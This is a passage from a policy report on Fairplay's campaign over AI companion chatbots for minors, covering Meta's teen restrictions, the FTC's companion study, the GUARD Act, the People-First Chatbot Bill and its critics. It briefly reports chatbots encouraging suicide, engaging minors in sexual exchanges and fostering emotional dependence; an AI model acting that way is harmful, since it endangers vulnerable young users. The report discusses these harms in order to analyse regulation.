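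Senator Ed Markey went further than most of his colleagues, urging Meta on September 8 to bar minors from its chatbots entirely. He pointed out that Meta officially kept children off its platforms while its standards discussed how to chat with them. He had first made the request in September 2023, about 19 months before Fairplay's letter (Markey, 2025). His request, unlike the coalition's, allowed Meta to readmit minors once it had adequately shown that the chatbots would not endanger their privacy and safety.

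Fairplay does not appear to have published a response to the Reuters report. Its letter came three months earlier, but nothing connects Fairplay to the leak or to Reuters' investigation.

### Meta's changes for teenagers

At the end of August 2025, Meta announced changes that its spokesperson Stephanie Otway called "interim". The company would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and to direct them to professional help. Teenagers would lose access to personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" but keep those meant for education and creativity, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). Training a model to avoid a subject is less dependable than removing the product, and Common Sense Media's testers were still finding failures two weeks later.

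In October, Meta promised parental controls for early 2026. Parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and learn what their children were discussing. Fortune (2025) reported that they would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant. This was a serious gap because some of the worst test results, including Common Sense Media's, had come from the assistant.

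On January 23, 2026, before the controls were ready, Meta announced that within weeks teenagers would lose access to AI characters in all its apps worldwide (Reuters, *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally*, 2026). This is the closest Meta has come to what Fairplay asked for, but the company presented it as a pause while it built a version for teenagers with parental controls. The new characters would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, 2026). Characters limited to these subjects could still be companions, so the replacement would not satisfy a coalition that objected to companions as such.

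It is hard to say whose pressure led to the pause. Fairplay's letter was more than eight months old by then. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) mentions inquiries by the FTC and the Texas attorney general, and a child safety suit by New Mexico that was about to go to trial. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about its chatbots out of that trial. Meta therefore had reasons to pause teens' access that had little to do with the letter, although Fairplay may have helped keep the subject on politicians' agendas.

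Meta added parental supervision for its assistant. In July 2026 it introduced alerts to parents when a child discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). An alert could bring an adult into a crisis that would otherwise stay private, which Garcia said Character.AI had no way to do. A list of topics is less useful because it might show a parent that a child asked about relationships, but not whether the chatbot answered like a teacher or a boyfriend.

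Meta also agreed in August 2026 to pay about $18 billion over ten years to settle states' claims that its social media products had harmed children. The main terms include a two-hour daily limit for minors, blocks at night and stronger age verification (Wilkins, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, 2026). None of the terms Wilkins lists deals with chatbots. Experts quoted in ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026) thought such protections would not transfer easily to AI, because young people use it differently.

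Better age checks could still help indirectly, since a rule for teenagers protects only those whom Meta recognizes as teenagers. The January pause covered users who had given a teenager's birth date, but a 15-year-old can claim to be 19. *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* (Holt, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta expanded its use of AI to detect teenagers who claim to be adults on Instagram, Facebook and Threads. None of these measures for teenagers' accounts meets the coalition's demand that Meta also stop offering adults companions that imitate minors.

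### The FTC's study of AI companions

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. The companies were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram (owned by Meta), Meta itself, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. All three commissioners voted for the orders.

The FTC issued the September orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. Such a study gathers information for the agency, lawmakers and the public, while an enforcement investigation examines possible violations and can lead to penalties. In May, EPIC and Fairplay had asked for enforcement against Google alone, under one law, so the orders were broader than their request but a less immediate threat to Google.

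The companies had 45 days from receiving the orders to reply, according to PPC Land. They had to describe, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, and use or share what people tell the chatbots (FTC, 2025). *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) adds that the FTC wanted figures by age group on who uses companions, how long they use them, and which characters are most popular. The FTC also asked how common sexual exchanges between chatbots and minors are.

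These figures would be more useful than another round of tests, because only the companies have records of what their chatbots send to ordinary users.

In the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*, the commissioners justified the study by citing media reports that companies had released companions without adequately checking the risks to children. They also wrote that AI needed room to innovate. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) began with Adam Raine's death and cited both the Journal's tests and Meta's leaked standards. Meador called chatbots "products like any other" and wanted the FTC to act if later, targeted investigations found violations. His view resembles Garcia's position in court, but he was writing about consumer protection law, and his statement does not affect whether a family can recover damages.

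Holyoak had called for a study before Fairplay wrote to Meta or Google. The earliest call she cites was in a speech on April 22, 2025, four days before the Journal published its tests. Neither the resolution nor the two commissioners' statements mention Fairplay, and Fairplay does not appear to have published a response to the orders. Its letters may have added to the pressure on the FTC, but there is no evidence that they caused the study.

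No findings appear to have come out by early December 2026, almost 15 months after the orders. One subject of the study, how companies share people's conversations, has become more pressing now that Character.AI's chat histories may be sold in its bankruptcy.

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, separately from the companion study. The investigation concerns possible violations of the FTC Act, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The first reports did not describe the conduct under investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), so it is unclear whether the investigation covers companions for minors.

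## What law does Fairplay want, and what do its critics say?

The five witnesses at Senator Josh Hawley's hearing on chatbots on September 16, 2025, were three parents (Garcia, Raine and Doe), Torney of Common Sense Media, and the psychologist Mitch Prinstein. Nobody from Fairplay testified. In January 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee held a broader hearing on technology and young people.

In October 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

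### The GUARD Act

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026, while bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Hawley's office, 2026). The vote was 22–0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Before the vote, families who say chatbots harmed their children wrote to the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees to ask for strict safeguards (*Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, Axios, 2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill since, and the bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

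A House version of the ban, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Everyone would need an account to use any chatbot, companion or not. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts on the day the law took effect and reopen each one only after verifying the owner's age with government identification or another reliable method. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Minors would lose access to companions, even if their parents approved.

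At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, chatbots would also have to disclose that they are not human. A company would face a fine of up to $100,000 per offense for recklessly releasing a chatbot that encouraged suicide or risked drawing minors into sexual conduct.

Fairplay and seven other groups welcomed the bill in October 2025 but asked for three changes in Fairplay's *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025). They wanted a stronger definition of AI companions to cover more of the chatbots causing harm. Adam Raine's case shows why the definition matters, since OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT to answer questions, not to be a friend. They also wanted the law to ban features that maximize engagement at the expense of young people's safety, which they called the most effective approach. Lastly, they wanted age verification to focus on keeping dangerous features away from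 minors. The House version, introduced six months later, still requires age checks for every user and has no rule against features that maximize engagement.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

By then Fairplay had helped write its own bill, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which it released with EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America in January 2026 as a template for legislators to adapt. More than 70 organizations endorsed it, including labor unions, groups that combat sexual exploitation and an AI safety group, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). The current text is the June revision, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). It covers users of every age and any automated system that simulates conversation, so a company could not avoid it by calling its product an assistant.

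Most of the detailed prohibitions concern data. A company could not use anyone's conversations to choose or tailor advertising, a practice Meta announced it would begin in December 2025. It could not sell chat logs, which would seem to rule out selling Character.AI's chat histories in bankruptcy. It would need an adult's consent to train a model on that person's chats, and it could not train on a minor's chats at all. It also could not profile a user's emotional vulnerabilities beyond what the user's request required.

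Another data clause would give parents more power than the bill's summary suggests. A company would need a parent's consent to process the chat log of a child under 13 or under 18, depending on which age the state's legislature chose. "Processing" includes any use or storage of what the user types, so a chatbot could hardly reply without processing it. In a state that chose 18, a 17-year-old would need a parent's permission to use even a homework assistant.

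Companies would have to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot before its first reply, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks whether it is a real person. Companies could not imply that the chatbot's advice is equivalent to a doctor's or lawyer's, or that the conversation is confidential.

The bill's main protection for minors would require companies to turn off any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of death, a suicide attempt, a psychiatric emergency, compulsive use or emotional dependence. It would apply when a company knows, or should know from the circumstances, that a user is under 18. The bill defines users as emotionally dependent if their words or behavior indicate that they rely on the chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or social connection.

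The bill names no features and leaves the state's attorney general to write the rules. Unprompted messages and declarations of affection would be obvious candidates for regulation. In the January version, Winters and colleagues included no separate duty for minors and asked companies to reduce whatever risks the attorney general specified.

The model bill's liability section is stricter than the drafters' comparison with faulty airbags implies. An airbag maker normally pays only if the airbag was defective. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the technology policy group Public Knowledge, says a chatbot's design must normally be unreasonably dangerous, and the defect must have caused the injury, for the company to be liable. The bill would make a company pay whenever its chatbot injured a user, even if the chatbot was not defective and the company had been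 careful. The injured person would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

### How the bill would apply to one teenager

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot every evening for 30 days. She often mentions her ninth-grade teachers, so the company should know she is a minor. She tells the chatbot that it is her main source of emotional support. The company never shows her the required notices, and it uses her chats to train its next model.

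Her simplest claim would be about the training. She could sue, in practice through a parent, for $5,000 per violation or her actual losses, whichever was greater. She would not have to show that the training had hurt her, because under the bill the violation itself counts as an injury. But the bill doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court could award $150,000 if it counted each evening's chat separately, or $5,000 if it counted one training run.

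She would recover $5,000 in total for the missing notices, however many the company had left out, or her actual losses if those were higher. Without that limit, a company that forgot an hourly notice could owe a heavy user far more than she was likely to have lost as a result.

Her remark about emotional support fits the definition of emotional dependence almost exactly, but a user's dependence is not itself a violation. Under the model bill, the attorney general, a district attorney or a municipality would have to show that the company had left on a feature that created an unreasonable risk of dependence. She could not sue under that section herself. If she had attempted suicide, she could sue over the injury under the liability section, provided she could prove that the chatbot had caused it.

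Her position would be stronger under the federal version, H.R. 9619, which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced on July 9, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would let her sue over the risky feature and would set a high minimum award.

| What the company did | Model bill, June 2026 | H.R. 9619 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model on her chats | $5,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater | Up to $10,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater |
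| Left out the notices | $5,000 in total, or actual losses if greater | Up to $10,000 in total, or actual losses if greater |
| Left on a risky feature that made her dependent | Only public officials can sue | Actual losses plus at least $100,000 |
| Left on a risky feature that led to a suicide attempt | Officials can sue over the feature, and she can sue over the injury | Actual losses plus at least $250,000 |

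A court could multiply the federal awards by up to five if the company had acted willfully or knowingly. H.R. 9619 also sets the age for parental consent at 18, lets users have their chat logs deleted, and gives enforcement powers to the FTC and the states. Another provision, largely unrelated to companions, would let people who reach a customer service chatbot insist on a human operator located in the United States.

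The federal bill gives families a much better chance of enforcing the rule on risky features when officials are slow or short of money. It also sets its second-largest minimum award for emotional dependence, the hardest of the listed harms to define. The definition includes users who are distressed at the prospect of losing access to a chatbot, a reaction many teenagers would also report about a game.

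### What happened to the bill

H.R. 9619 had not left the House Energy and Commerce Committee by August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9619 (119th)*. Its two lead sponsors are Democrats in a Republican-controlled House. Other bills have moved further. The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, has passed a committee. It would require companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents control how children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The House has passed a package of online safety bills that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

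Representative Monique Priestley of Vermont was the first state legislator to introduce the model bill. The Vermont Legislature's *H.784* (2026) repeats some of the model bill's definitions word for word. Legislators in seven states had introduced versions by July, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026). There is no sign that any state has enacted one. The Vermont bill is missing from the late-August list of bills that have passed at least one legislative chamber in Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so it had probably stalled before then.

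Many states chose laws that are much narrower than Fairplay's bill on liability and data. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots and similar products by July 1, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. Most build on laws that California and New York passed in 2025, which require warnings that a chatbot is not human and measures against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Reminders every three hours are common, and Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require them hourly for minors.

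Companies have also tried to influence the state laws. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they sought wording to exempt some of their key products. For instance, a law that covered only dedicated companion apps would leave out Gemini and ChatGPT.

### Does the bill fit the demand to Meta?

Eight months after asking Meta to withdraw companions from minors, Fairplay released a bill that its drafters say "does not outlaw chatbots". The approaches differ partly because the bill covers every chatbot, including those that help with algebra, whereas the earlier demand concerned one kind of product from a company with a bad record.

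The two could also have much the same effect on companions. If an attorney general decided that a persistent persona, expressions of love and unprompted messages all created an unreasonable risk for minors, a company would have to disable them, and little of the companion would remain. A more lenient attorney general might forbid only the unprompted messages. A teenager could then still have an AI friend, which Fairplay had asked Meta to rule out, so the positions are consistent only if the rules are strict.

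A legislator might reasonably support both kinds of law, to keep minors away from products sold as friends and to set design rules for everything else. Foushee, who introduced H.R. 9619, also cosponsored the House version of the GUARD Act.

### Age checks and adults' privacy

To enforce a ban for minors, companies have to find out who is a minor, and the GUARD Act would make them check every user. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has long opposed age-verification laws because of their effects on adults. Adults would have to show identification or submit to another kind of check before asking a chatbot about a drinking problem or a violent husband, and some would decide not to ask. Others have no suitable identification, and any store of identity documents can leak.

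The House version addresses some of this by limiting companies to the data they need, requiring them to encrypt it in transit, and barring them from selling it or keeping it longer than necessary. These rules would reduce the damage from a leak, but adults would still lose their anonymity. The privacy objection to the GUARD Act is a good one, and Fairplay partly shares it.

Fairplay's model bill does not require age checks. It relies on what a company knows or should know about a user's age. Some state bills require more certainty. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that Hawaii's bill applied certain rules only when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Some safety advocates regard such wording as a loophole for companies that have a good idea of a user's age but have never been told it. Fairplay's standard would close that loophole,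 but a company facing a minimum award of $250,000 might start checking everyone's age to be safe, even though the bill doesn't require it.

In March 2026, Fairplay, EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy wrote to the FTC about data collected for age checks. In a February policy statement, the FTC had allowed general-audience websites to collect personal details from all users, without asking parents first, to work out who was a child. The three groups objected that this bypassed COPPA's main protection. They also criticized the statement's security, oversight and deletion standards, its broad definition of age verification, and its lack of safeguards against demographic bias (EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026)).

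The FTC was trying to solve a real problem, because a website operator can't ask a child's parents for consent until it suspects that the user is a child. Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy replied that companies such as Meta and Google mostly know already which users are children. That is plausible for companies with years of user data, but a new app has none. The groups asked for formal rules that would match the strength of age checks to the risk, which seems better than checking everyone or no one.

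### Parents and useful support

Ambrose argues for leaving most of these decisions to families. Parents could mark a child's phone or tablet once with a "child flag", and the device would then tell apps and websites that its user is underage. Nobody would have to upload identification. Parents could set time limits and content filters to suit the child, whereas a ban treats a 17-year-old who practices difficult conversations with a chatbot like a 9-year-old who thinks one is alive. A ban would also take a source of support away from teenagers who have nobody else to talk to, even if a parent and a therapist both thought the chatbot was helping.

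Fairplay usually answers that parents should not have to police products that companies could make safer. Doe had set parental controls, and her son still came to harm. A child flag also does nothing for children whose parents never switch it on, who may have the least support at home. Mullin (2026), writing for the civil liberties group EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to the leading Senate bill that relies on parental controls.

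The parents' rights objection is strong against the GUARD Act but much weaker against Fairplay's own bill, which would let teenagers keep using chatbots and require parental consent for at least the youngest. Ambrose's flag could make that bill work better, because a company that received the flag would know, without collecting anyone's identification, that it had to disable risky features.

### Liability for useful products

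Critics can also argue that the bill might discourage companies from letting chatbots support teenagers. For example, a chatbot might respond well when a teenager confides in it about a parent's death, suggesting a counselor and encouraging the teenager to talk to an aunt. If the teenager is later hurt and a jury thinks the conversations contributed, the company could owe damages despite having done everything reasonable. Its safest course would be to block minors or end any conversation that turned emotional, which would leave a lonely teenager with only a hotline number. Ambrose makes a related complaint about bills with "nebulous" definitions of harm.

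Supporters can reply that strict liability puts the cost of injuries on the company, which can test and change the product, instead of on a grieving family. Families also wouldn't have to prove what the company's engineers should have known. They would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is very difficult, as the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths show. The duty to disable features covers only "unreasonable" risks, and the attorney general's rules would make that term more specific.

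Those replies justify strict liability only for a defective chatbot, and the bill would be easier to defend if it required a defect. Its drafters say they wrote it to survive constitutional challenges, but a company penalized for harm from a well-designed conversation could raise the First Amendment argument that Judge Conway left open in Garcia's case.

### State laws and federal preemption

The last major objection is that companies will face a different law in every state. By November 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, which publishes Gluck and Fryc's tracker, had counted about 126 chatbot bills across 37 states. The bills define chatbots differently and set different standards for when a company should know a user's age. A large company can hire lawyers to handle these differences, but a small one might leave some states or build for the strictest, in effect letting that state's legislature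 write the rules for the others. Fairplay's model could reduce the variation if many states copied it, but it still lets each state choose the age for parental consent and write its own rules on features.

Congress could preempt the state laws, replacing them with one national standard. Fairplay opposes any preemption that would weaken protections for children. In June 2026, Golin criticized the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act because it did nothing about several harms that chatbots had already caused and risked limiting what states could do. He said in Fairplay's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Falls Short* (2026) that a federal law "cannot restrict states' ability" to keep children safe from AI. According to Fairplay, H.R. 9619 expressly protects state laws and existing lawsuits. It would set a national minimum and let states go further, so companies would still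 face different laws in different states.

The dispute continued in September, when Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Brennen notes that even President Trump's December 2025 order against burdensome state AI laws listed child safety among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. Fairplay's position is easiest to defend while no federal chatbot law is in force, because preemption would then remove protections children already have in exchange for ones they might get. The companies' case for a single standard would be much better if Congress passed a strong law with a private right to sue.
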